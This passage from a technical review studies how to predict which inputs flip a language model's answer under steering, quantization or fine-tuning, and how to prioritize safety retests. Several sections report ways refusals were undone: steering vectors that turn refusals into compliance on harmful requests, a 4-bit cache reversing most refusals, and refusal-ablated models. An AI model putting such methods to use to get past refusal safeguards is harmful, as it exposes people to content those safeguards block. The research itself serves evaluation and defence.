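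Billa comes closest to examining single inputs when analyzing prompts on which steering failed to make the target the top token. Billa clustered these prompts by five features of their activations.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points against the steering vector |
| Like the successes | 10–35% | None; the right token ranks second to fifth |
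| Unstable | 10–27% | High sensitivity, far from the average activation |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity, little of the concept |

The ranges cover three families of prompts. Billa attributes the wrong-direction failures to missing knowledge in the model, but they could instead result from how the vector is defined. It runs from the other prompts toward the target prompts, so a prompt with another answer will tend to lie on the side away from the target prompts whether or not the model knows the concept. Up to about a third of the failures looked just like successes on all five features, so a predictor relying on those features would miss them.

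### Forecasts from the first few words

Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome of individual steering attempts, each combining one prompt, one concept and one strength. They used three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights and 150 concepts, ranging from "response with emojis" to the persona of a lawyer. Testing two ways of building vectors and up to 45 strengths brought the total to 1.4 million replies. Another model labelled each reply as too weak (the concept was missing), successful (the concept appeared in a sensible answer) or too strong (the reply failed to answer the prompt). Human judges largely agreed with the labels.

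Averaged over all steering strengths, 11% to 23% of steering attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased, so a prompt that responds at one strength can fail at a higher one. Formatting concepts, such as emojis and capital letters, were harder to steer toward than tones or personas.

To forecast an outcome, the researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, so any difference between the activations came from steering. A set of decision trees made the forecast from measures of this difference, such as its size and its cosine with the steering vector, along with the vector's length and the steering strength. The direction in which the activations moved was more useful than the distance, and the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the feature importance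 in the main tests.

The table gives the forecasts' macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for vectors built from average differences. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Familiar concepts appeared in the predictor's training data, but with different prompts.

| Model | Familiar concepts, all measures | Familiar concepts, length and strength only | New concepts, all measures | New concepts, length and strength only |
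|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.9 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.0 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 64.1 |

On familiar concepts in Llama-3.2-3B, the vector's length and the steering strength predicted the outcome almost as well as all the measures together, although neither depends on the prompt. Each concept has its own vector, so the length can help identify the concept, and the strength shows whether the push is weak or strong for that concept. A predictor can therefore score 80 without being good at telling prompts apart.

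The activation measures add 8 to 17 points on new concepts. The predictor correctly labelled 87% to 93% of the attempts that were too strong, but it was less reliable on the outcomes that matter most for flips, labelling 20% to 37% of successful attempts as too weak.

When the researchers used the forecasts to choose up to 20 strengths to try for each prompt and concept, they found a successful one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the method has to start steering each prompt before it can make a forecast. A training measure would be available before any steering, so it would be useful even with a lower score if it could rule out many prompts.

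### When a concept becomes steerable

Research that does involve training mostly tracks concepts across saved checkpoints. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, researchers briefly fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model CrystalCoder on dialogue so that each could hold a conversation, then tried to steer them toward six emotions. Steering toward anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which its effect rose sharply. Earlier checkpoints could already express anger when a prompt asked for it.

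The researchers found a similar pattern when they built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. But they used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, and the scale of a model's activations can change during training. Some of the apparent delay might be due to using a strength that didn't suit the earlier checkpoints.

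In their LessWrong post about OLMo checkpoints, Maruyama and Pace avoided part of this problem by always steering the same finished model. They took vectors from six stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, each pointing from harmless requests toward harmful ones, and added them to the final chat version. The earliest vectors were so long that they made the model's replies incoherent, and shortening them did not give reliable control. Vectors from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected direction, and vectors from after instruction training had much larger effects. The step 100,000 figure is approximate because the study was exploratory and covered only six stages.

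Their results also show that good separation between two sets of requests is a poor sign that a concept has become steerable if the sets use different words. Even in an untrained network, the vectors distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of about 0.9 because the wording differed. After the researchers reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Steering toward harmfulness raised the refusal rate from about 32% to nearly 100% in some cases, but steering away from it lowered the rate only slightly. How easily an input flips can therefore depend on the direction of steering.

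All these dates are for concepts, so every prompt about anger has the same one.

### The training data behind the vector

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) records flips at a level closer to single inputs. It tests whether a model is easier to steer with vectors built from its own fine-tuning data. The test model was Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public. The control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is built on the same base model but is not known to have trained on any of the datasets tested.

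Each vector came from 128 requests that received a refusal and 128 that received a helpful answer. The researchers subtracted it on harmful requests to produce compliance and added it on harmless ones to produce refusal. They tried a range of whole-number strengths on each prompt and counted it as flipped if any strength gave a coherent reply of the intended kind. They also recorded the lowest strength that worked. The table shows the share of prompts flipped, averaged over the two directions.

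| Data behind the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Flipped in Tülu (%) | Flipped in Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out | No | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7 | 93.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9 | 79.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0 | 66.7 |

Vectors from Tülu's training data flipped 6.6 points more on average in Tülu than vectors from other data. But the same datasets had an even larger advantage in Llama, 9.0 points, so having trained on the data does not seem to be the reason. CoCoNot gives the cleanest comparison because Tülu trained on only some of its examples, and vectors from those examples and from the rest steered Tülu equally well. Excluding one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, shrinks the advantage to 1.2 points in Tülu and 3.9 in Llama.

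Developers often keep their fine-tuning data private, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on, using membership scores based on signs such as an unusually low loss. For refusals, the scores separated Tülu's training data from other data with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97, but the length of the reply alone reached 0.81. Among examples from the same source and in the same style, the scores were barely better than chance, at 0.52 to 0.54, so they mostly reflected the style of the data.

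In Tülu, steering vectors made from the 128 highest-scoring examples of each kind flipped 97.4% to 97.9% of prompts, compared with an average of 96.6% for random selections. This small gain could be due to chance. In Llama, selecting examples by score made steering worse. With one score, the vectors flipped 48.9% of prompts, compared with 94.3% for random selections.

These membership scores are a kind of training measure, but they describe the examples used to build the vector, not the prompts it flips. The flip records would suit a study of single inputs. Because the best vectors flipped nearly every prompt at some strength, the useful outcome to measure is the lowest strength that flipped each prompt. With a vector built from all seven datasets, the median of this lowest strength in Tülu was 5 for one set of harmful requests and 1 for one set of harmless requests.

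Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, also worked on the data behind the intervention. Instead of giving every example equal weight, they used influence functions to estimate how much training on each one would strengthen the concept. If I is an example's influence score, in standard deviations above the average, its weight is

w = exp(I/τ) / Σ exp(I/τ),

where the sum runs over all the examples and τ controls how much the scores matter. With τ = 1, an example one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one.

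The clearest gains were in reducing toxic text. Gemma-2-2B produced toxic continuations for 34.4% of prompts without steering, 9.5% with a method that learns adjustments to the activations of all layers together, and 1.8% when that method used the influence weights. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 26.8%, 10.1% and 5.2%. The weights did not change MMLU accuracy. A simpler method did badly when it used the weights to make Llama write about objects such as balloons. Llama mentioned the object in 2.9% of replies, down from 25.1% with equal weights, and its MMLU accuracy was 29%, compared with 56% for the unsteered model.

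The influence scores agreed only weakly with a ranking based on activations (rank correlation 0.32), so gradients can contain information that a simple projection of the activations misses. This is encouraging for training measures in general. However, Dixon and colleagues scored the toxic or concept-bearing examples used to design the intervention, and did not test whether an input's influence score predicts how that input responds to steering.

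### Would late-learned inputs be easier to steer?

None of these studies compares how a model learned each input with how that input responds to a single steering vector at a fixed strength. There are good arguments that the comparison could go either way.

Late-learned inputs may be easier to flip because they are often difficult. The model may score the right answer only slightly above the alternatives, so weak steering would be enough to change its answer. Gottesman and colleagues' finding that false statements in a prompt more easily override facts with an unstable training history also supports this. In a related experiment, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages that contradicted facts it had learned, and added a vector that favours the passage over memory. The model then followed the passage 56.9% of the time,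 compared with 46.0% for a random vector of the same length. If the two results reflect the same weakness, facts that the model learned late or repeatedly lost should have flipped more often, but Gupta and Gupta did not group the facts by training history.

Late-learned inputs may resist steering because their slope along the steering vector is small. The vector is an average over many examples, so it mainly contains what they share. A late-learned input may depend on features of its own, and its gradient may then overlap little with the vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016. The curvature edit described earlier is consistent with this explanation, because it removed memorized text by deleting weight directions that few examples use. That support is indirect, since the edit changed weights and steering changes activations.

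Suppose an early-learned input has a margin of 4 and loses 2 per unit of steering strength, so it flips at a strength of 2. A late-learned input with a margin of 1 flips at a strength of 1 if it loses 1 per unit, but at 5 if it loses 0.2. The order could also differ between training examples and new inputs, because a model that memorizes a training text can give it a large margin even if it learned the text late.

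More evidence supports the argument from margins, because small margins predict flips under several other interventions. The argument from slopes is harder to judge, since Tan and colleagues showed that slopes depend partly on something as trivial as which letter labels an answer. If late learning both shrinks the margin and weakens the response to the vector, the two effects could cancel out in a count of flips. Researchers should therefore test separately whether training history predicts the starting margin and whether it predicts the slope.

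## Testing whether training history adds to what the finished model shows

A tester who has the finished model can measure its margins, losses and gradients directly, so there is a strong argument that training history cannot improve on what the model shows.

### The objection from the final weights

Let θ be the final weights, x an input and v an intervention, including any random choices it involves. With greedy decoding and fixed software, these determine the outcome:

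flip = f(θ, x, v).

Two training runs that ended with exactly the same weights would have the same flips, however different their histories. Someone who knew θ, x and v completely, and could do the calculation, would learn nothing more about them from the training record. Fine-tuning that resumes with the training algorithm's saved state is a rare exception, because that state can hold information that is not in the weights, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients.

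The objection is correct that the weights determine the outcome, but the only sure way to get the outcome from them is to apply the intervention and run the model, which a prediction is meant to avoid. In practice, researchers predict from a few summaries, such as the margin, which leave out most of what the weights contain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) offers a useful comparison with encryption, which removes none of a text's information but makes it much harder to use.

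*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to a family of predictors that someone can actually use. Suppose a researcher uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Let B stand for the measurements from the finished model and T for the training measures. H(flip | B) is the lowest average loss that such a predictor can reach from B, where the loss on each input is −log of the probability it gave to what really happened. History then adds

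gain = H(flip | B) − H(flip | B, T).

This gain can be positive even though it would be zero for someone with complete knowledge of the weights. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with information theory because a new feature can make existing information easier to use without adding any.

Training history is most likely to help with training examples that the model fits almost perfectly, because their final losses are all close to zero even though the model learned some from general patterns and memorized others. It is least likely to help where the margin already predicts nearly every flip, or where the tester can run the intervention on every input.

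### Where history has beaten the final state

The clearest example comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The strongest attacks require training hundreds of extra models, some with the example and some without it. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried to find the examples most exposed to such attacks from the training log alone. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and recorded every image's loss after each epoch. They then scored each image by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its losses.

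A leading attack could confidently identify 92% of the 250 images with the largest gaps, compared with about 10% of all the training images. Choosing 250 images by final loss raised the share only to 21%, and choosing by the difference between the two highest probabilities raised it to 20%. An easy image and a hard one that the model memorized can both have a very low final loss, and the record of losses helps tell them apart. Keeping that record added almost nothing to training time, or about 20% when it required a separate pass through the images.

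A weak result for the margin does not prove that the finished model lacks the information, because there may be a better way to read it. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, used only the finished model and its training data. They combined the model's error on an example, e, with its leverage, h, which measures how unusual the example's last-layer activations are. For linear regression, their estimate of how much the loss on the example would rise without it in the training set is

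2e²h.

Two examples with an error of 0.5 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.4 would score 0.05 and 0.20. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of images with the highest scores included about 62% of the most exposed 1%, compared with 54% when the researchers ranked images by loss. On CIFAR-100, the figures were about 36% and 24%. The score beat the loss in seven of eight settings. Dorseuil and colleagues did not test the score against loss records, and they measured success differently from Pollock and colleagues, so it isn't clear how much of history's advantage would remain.

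Both studies concern training examples, whereas *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) covers new inputs. It compares the label given by each saved checkpoint with the finished model's label, gives more weight to late disagreements, and uses the result to decide which images the model should decline to classify. At an error rate of 1%, the model could classify 86.4% of CIFAR-10 test images with this method, compared with 79.1% when it instead declined the images with the lowest top probability. On photographs of house numbers, at an error rate of 0.5%, the figures were 88.1% and 70.0%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) extends the method to numerical predictions and time series.

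This method suits flip prediction because it works on any new input without the right answer. But it predicts errors rather than flips, and Rabanser and colleagues used checkpoint disagreement in place of the model's confidence without testing whether it adds anything to that confidence. A method that changed the training procedure did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, at 86.1%.

Differences in history can also fade by the end of training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied a version of GPT-2 that reasons in its hidden activations instead of writing out its steps. They edited logic problems so that the correct answer changed, then grouped the problems by whether the model's answer followed the edit at different points in training. For 41 problems, the answer followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48. For 68, it followed the edit at epoch 15 but had stopped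 by epoch 16. For 37, it followed the edit at neither epoch 15 nor epoch 48.

The researchers then replaced the hidden reasoning with random noise and measured how far the margin fell on the edited problems. At epoch 16, it fell by a median of 0.92, 0.58 and 3.37 in the three groups. By epoch 48, the median drops were 0.13, 0.20 and 0.25. The groups are small and reflect responses to edits, not learning speed, but the result shows why a study has to measure fragility in the finished model.

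### A simple model of flips

Suppose an intervention changes an input's margin m by a random amount with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The answer flips if the margin falls by more than m, so

flip probability = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table works through three inputs.

| Input | Margin m | Spread s | m/s | Flip probability |
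|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 25% |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 2% |
| C | 3 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 23% |

Ranking the inputs by margin correctly puts A ahead of B, but it treats B and C as equally safe. C flips about ten times as often as B, despite the model's high confidence in its answer. A training measure could beat the margin by distinguishing inputs like C from inputs like B.

However, the finished model also contains clues about the spread. If an intervention adds independent noise with standard deviation τ to each activation, then for small τ the margin changes by about ∇m · δ, where δ is the noise and ∇m is the gradient of the margin. The standard deviation of that change is

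s = τ‖∇m‖.

Calculating the gradient of the margin m takes one extra pass through the model, so a training measure has to predict flips better than the ratio m/‖∇m‖, not just better than m alone.

The formula also needs changing when an intervention shifts the margin by an average of μ. The flip probability is then Φ(−(m + μ)/s). Steering that lowers B's margin by an average of 2 would raise its flip probability from 2% to 25%. Training history might help to predict μ even if it doesn't help to predict the margin or the spread.

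A flip rate above 50% can show that the mean is not zero, because under the simple formula an answer with a positive margin has at most a 50% chance of flipping. A 4-bit cache reversed about 90% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, so it must have pushed most of those margins in the same direction. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) treats consistent departures from a version of the formula as a sign that the noise has structure.

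### How well the margin already does

For some kinds of compression, the margin predicts flips so well that training history can add almost nothing. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) recorded about 100,000 token choices in each of two language models, LLaDA and Dream, before and after quantization. The margin predicted which choices flipped with an AUC of 0.987 in LLaDA and 0.939 in Dream. About half of the choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped, as the formula predicts for near ties. A normal curve with a single spread for all inputs matched the observed flip rates to within 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average in the two models.

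*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) similarly found that the size of the error inside the model did not distinguish tokens that flipped from tokens that didn't, but their margins differed by a factor of about 150. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which compresses a small model that chooses among options, found that the margin predicted flips less well under some forms of compression than others, with an AUC ranging from 0.72 to 0.99. Margins after compression were roughly a linear function, cm + b, of the original margin m, with some scatter. A formula based on that line predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points, but it gives two items with the same margin the same risk.

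Inputs like C occur in practice. *The Vulnerability Window* also tested language models that judge which of two replies is better. In two of six settings, the normal formula predicted too few flips. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which flipped 37.6% of its decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6%. Some of these flips had margins three to five times the typical noise, where the formula predicts a flip about 0.1% of the time or less. Either compression disturbed those inputs much more than the others, or it pushed their margins in a consistent direction. A training measure would be most useful for inputs like these.

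Studies that change the input instead of the model show a similar pattern. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 3,360 French questions in original, lightly edited and heavily edited versions. The edits removed apostrophes and accents or added typing errors. They divided the questions each model originally answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 73% to 97% of the correct-to-wrong flips under light editing and 63% to 94% under heavy editing.

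For these models, a training measure might help more by predicting which answers with small gaps will flip than by finding flips among answers with larger gaps. Under heavy editing, Qwen3-32B had 79 correct-to-wrong flips, and only 5 were outside the quarter of answers with the smallest gaps. Gemma-3-4B had 178, with 65 outside that quarter. Even inside it, only about 11% of Qwen's answers and 22% of Gemma's flipped.

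A study can also make training history look useful by comparing it with a weak baseline, such as the model's stated confidence. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), models acting as judges always rated their confidence between 70 and 100, but reversed 74% of their decisions when someone appealed to authority. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), conversational pressure overturned 9.3% of correct answers in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third. Those are about 18 and 12 answers out of 193 each, a difference that could easily be chance. A study should instead compare training history with margins calculated from logits.

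### Other readings of the finished model

*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines fragility by the margin itself. Its training method targets answers that are wrong or have only a small lead after a change to the input, and the paper calls the second kind correct but fragile. The required lead, γ, is a percentile of the margins on separate validation questions, because raw margins are not comparable between models. If no option's score changes by more than γ/2, no margin changes by more than γ, so an answer with a lead larger than γ will not flip. An intervention that moves some inputs much further than others can break this condition, and the definition would then miss input C.

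Li and colleagues also track which wrong options gain probability, since several correct answers may drift toward the same wrong one. Knowing which option is the runner-up could therefore help predict flips, and recording it takes no extra work.

A more direct approach is to disturb the finished model and see which inputs this affects most. The LessWrong post *Interpreting Complexity* disturbs the weights over a series of steps. Each step moves the weights a little down the gradient of the loss, adds random noise and pulls them back toward their trained values. An input's complexity score is based on how much its loss rises on average over these steps.

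When a small classifier of handwritten digits was trained with 10% wrong labels, the mislabeled images had much higher scores than the rest. With correct labels, most of the highest-scoring images were misshapen or ambiguous digits. The score did not correlate with an image's initial loss, so it may measure the spread s better than the loss does. The post does not compare the score with the margin.

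The evidence from language models is thin. For a GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on children's stories and a few planted trigger phrases, the post lists four planted texts with scores from 270 to 364 and seven ordinary texts with scores from 170 to 217. Some of the planted texts contained long strings of digits or code, and the post notes that simpler gradient methods might also detect them. It does not establish whether high-scoring inputs are easier to flip with an attack.

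A thousand steps on 3,000 digits took about 30 seconds on a laptop. For a large language model, the same procedure would mean updating billions of weights many times and measuring every input again after each update. If saved checkpoints gave nearly the same ranking, training history could replace the procedure and take less computation. But Billa's steering tests showed that random noise is not the same as a chosen intervention.

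### A study on an open model

The following study could settle the question for one family of open models, such as OLMo-2 or Pythia.

1. Collect questions on at least ten topics, each with a known answer and a fixed set of options. Keep those that the finished model answers correctly with the options in several different orders. Analyze questions that appear in the training data separately from new ones.
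2. Run every available checkpoint on these questions. Calculate learning speed, the number of switches between right and wrong, average confidence in the right answer and disagreement with the final answer. Name one of these as the main measure, and save all of them before applying any intervention.
3. Measure the margin, loss and length of each question in the finished model, and note its topic. For a more demanding baseline, add the length of the margin's gradient, the runner-up and the flip rate under light random noise. For steering, add the activation measures that earlier studies used to forecast success.
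4. Apply steering, ablation and fine-tuning, each at four or more doses. Choose the doses on spare questions so that they flip between about 5% and 30% of answers. Repeat each with random controls of the same size (for fine-tuning, random weight changes).
5. Record flips and changes in margin for every question, following the recording procedure given earlier, including the repeats that estimate reliability.
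6. Divide the questions into fitting and test sets, keeping all questions about the same fact or passage together.
7. For each intervention and dose, fit one predictor on the baseline and another of the same kind on the baseline plus the training measures. Compare their losses on the test set.
8. Repeat the comparison on topics left out of the fitting, and then on a model left out of it.

The form of the control in step 4 can change the result. In one of the models that Jin, Yang and Wang tested, replacing the hidden reasoning with its average value changed 0.4% of answers, replacing it with noise changed 1.4%, and replacing it with zeros changed 36.9%. A study that used only zeros might mostly measure general damage to the model.

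If p is the flip probability, a basic version of the larger predictor in step 7 is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁m + b₂(loss) + b₃(length) + topic + cT,

where T is the main training measure. The baseline is the same formula without cT. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) follows the same principle in forecasting the results of fine-tuning. It gives one type of predictor the facts available beforehand, the signals from early training, or both, so that differences in performance reflect the information and not the predictor's flexibility. On new topics, the topic term has to come out of both formulas. Before testing on a new model, the researcher should convert margins to percentiles or another common scale.

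Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 test answers flip. Predicting a 10% chance for every answer gives an average loss of 0.325. Splitting the answers by margin gives 500 small-margin answers with an 18% flip rate and 500 large-margin answers with a 2% flip rate, which lowers the loss to 0.285. The training measure then splits the small-margin answers into 250 with a 28% flip rate and 250 with an 8% flip rate, which lowers the loss to 0.267. The gain from training history is the difference between the last two losses, 0.018.

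That number could matter to a tester who can recheck only 250 answers, even though it looks small. The tester would find 45 of the 100 flips on average by picking at random from the 500 answers with small margins, and 70 by also using the training measure.

A successful measure would be redundant if it predicted only the starting margin. The same data can show whether it also predicts the average change in the margin or the size of the changes across random controls.

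### Ways the study could mislead

Difficulty may cause both slow learning and flips, and including the margin only partly controls for it. Suppose an input's true difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with flips, 0.8 with the margin and 0.7 with learning speed (ignoring signs), and that the three have nothing else in common. Learning speed will still have a correlation of about 0.17 with flips after the researcher controls for the margin, because two imperfect measures of difficulty are better than one. Researchers can check for this problem by adding other measures of difficulty to the baseline, such as the accuracy of unrelated models on the same question. If the gain disappears, the training measure might still be useful to a tester, but the result would not show that history reveals anything besides difficulty.

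Lucky guesses can create a false pattern when a study keeps only correct answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 four-option questions and guesses on another 400, getting 100 of those right. If an intervention flips 3% of the known answers and 40% of the lucky guesses, it flips 18 known answers and 40 lucky guesses. The lucky guesses are then 14% of the correct answers but 69% of the flips. Guesses tend to have unstable histories, so a training measure could seem to predict fragility when it only detects guessing. If so, the effect should shrink when the researcher keeps only questions that the model gets right in every order of the options.

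Averaging over groups can make a weak correlation look nearly perfect, as in the earlier example with twelve images. A large gap between the correlation for group averages and the correlation for single inputs is a sign of this problem. Pooling topics can also make training history look more predictive than it is, if the model learned one topic late and the intervention happens to damage that topic. This apparent benefit disappears when the researcher compares questions within each topic.

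Near-duplicates let a predictor recognize a fact it has already seen instead of predicting a new flip. The predictor then does well on a random test set and poorly on new topics or passages. Near-duplicates also make the results look more precise than they are. If questions come in families of n, and flips within a family have a correlation of ρ, then N questions are worth only about

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

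independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 questions are worth about 364. Yu and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping questions from the same source in the same split and resampling whole sources when they calculated uncertainty.

Testing twenty training measures on three interventions at four doses gives 240 tests, and about 12 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if training history predicted nothing. A result that passes by chance tends to change from one dose to the next and to fail on new data. The evidence is much stronger when researchers name the main measure and dose beforehand, as Su and Zhang did with their predictions about forgetting, and keep one model untouched until the end, than when they pick out a good result afterwards.

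A predictor can also succeed because it was calculated using part of the outcome. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an answer can flip only if its margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. It warns against testing this rule with logit changes measured on the same input, because the rule must then hold. The same mistake occurs if any baseline or training measure uses the altered model's outputs. Suspiciously perfect predictions are a sign of this mistake, and saving every predictor's values before the intervention prevents it.

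When flips are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor finds them. If 1% of answers flip, a predictor that never predicts a flip is 99% accurate. Among 10,000 answers, a predictor that catches 80% of the flips and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers would flag 80 real flips and 990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. The study should report the share of real flips among the inputs with the highest predicted risk, along with the overall flip rate.

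Rare flips also make the results imprecise. With 20 flips among 400 answers, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is large enough to hide most realistic gains. With 100 flips among 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.03. The difference in AUC between two predictors tested on the same answers usually has a smaller standard error, but the study still needs enough questions to produce at least 100 flips at each dose it draws conclusions from.

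## Using flip predictions to choose safety tests

If a developer doesn't have time to repeat every safety test after fine-tuning, compressing or steering a model, it makes sense to start with the prompts whose answers have probably changed.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) distinguishes prioritization, which ranks all the prompts, from selection, which picks some and discards the rest and so can leave the testing incomplete. A ranked list suits safety tests better, because a tester who finds something alarming can keep working down it.

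The order can depend on the severity of the harm as well as flip probability. A prompt with a 5% chance of flipping should come before one with a 20% chance if the harm would be ten times as bad. For tests of refusal, the list should contain only requests that the original model refused, since the conditional flip rate covers only those.

### A budget of 1,000 tests

Suppose an intervention flips 200 of a developer's 10,000 prompts, and the developer has time to test 1,000. A random 1,000 will contain about 20 flips. If a predictor scores every prompt and the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts contain 40% of the flips, testing those finds 80 flips, four times as many, but misses the 120 among the other 9,000 prompts.

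The tester sees 80 flips in 1,000 tests, or 8%, when the true rate is 2%, so the result can't be read as a flip rate. No calculation can correct this, because the tester would have seen the same 80 flips whether the untested prompts contained no flips or a thousand.

To estimate the rate, the tester has to include some low-scoring prompts. Testing 500 from the top tenth and 500 from the rest finds about 40 flips in the first group and 7 in the second. The raw rate is 4.7%, still far too high, but the tester can now weight each group by its share of all the prompts:

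0.1 × (40/500) + 0.9 × (6.7/500) = 0.008 + 0.012 = 2%.

If W is a group's share of the prompts, p its flip rate and n the number tested, the standard error of this estimate is

√(sum over groups of W² p(1−p)/n).

That gives 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 random tests. Both figures ignore a small correction for sampling from a limited pool. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring prompts. The tester would estimate 80 flips in the top tenth, plus or minus 12, and 120 in the rest, plus or minus 46. The next table shows other ways to divide the 1,000 tests.

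| Tests in the top tenth | Tests in the rest | Flips found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 800 | 27 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 500 | 47 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 300 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 900 | 100 | 73 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 | No estimate possible |

Moving from 100 to 200 tests in the top tenth finds more flips and improves the estimate. Beyond 200, moving more tests there still finds more flips but makes the estimate worse. The estimate is best when the tester samples prompts roughly in proportion to the square root of their flip probability. Prompts in the top tenth are six times as likely to flip as the others, so this means sampling them about two and a half times as often.

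*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing tests for 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal activations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. Methods from survey sampling improved the accuracy estimates and did not consistently find fewer failures, which is similar to the result in the second row of the table.

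### Giving each prompt its own chance

The same weighting works without dividing prompts into groups. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws each test with a probability based on how useful its result should be. If a draw picks prompt i from a pool of N with probability q_i, and the tester makes M draws, a standard estimate of the flip rate is

(1/M) × sum over the draws of y_i/(N q_i),

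where y_i is 1 if the prompt flipped and 0 if it didn't. In the example with 500 tests from each group, a flip in the top tenth counts as 0.2 and a flip elsewhere as 1.8. The total is 40 × 0.2 + 6.7 × 1.8 = 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Active testing needs a guess about each prompt before testing it. The guess can come from a second model trained on the results so far, or it could come from a training measure. A poor guess makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every prompt has some chance of being drawn.

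Kaya used weighting to check an automatic judge that had labelled replies from the original Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy to 562 harmful requests. Both models had to continue the same eight-token opening of a compliant reply, which came from a copy of the model altered to stop it refusing. Kaya hand-labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently, 25 random pairs that it had called harmful in both models and 25 random pairs that it had called harmless in both. Harmful replies increased by 19.4 points according to the weighted hand labels, compared with 6.2 according to the judge's labels. The judge had also missed many harmful replies, labelling 21.1% of the model's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% by the weighted hand labels. Kaya would have overlooked many of those misses by checking only the pairs that the judge had labelled differently.

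The weighted estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The judge labeled both replies harmless in 393 pairs. Kaya checked 25 of these, so each checked pair represents about 16 pairs. If one of the 25 turned out to contain a harmful reply from only one of the models, the estimate would move by 2.8 points.

A tester also has to confirm the flips. Checking 47 of them with ten sampled replies from each of the two models takes 940 more replies, which nearly doubles the work in the example.

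### Scores from before and after the change

For compression, the original model's margins predict flips much better than the hypothetical predictor does. In tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, the 16.3% of questions on which the original model was least sure contained 86% to 100% of the flips caused by quantization. A training measure that found 40% of the flips in its top-ranked tenth of questions could still help rank questions within that uncertain group, but it would be a poor replacement for the margin.

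In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions, math problems and medical questions. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning.

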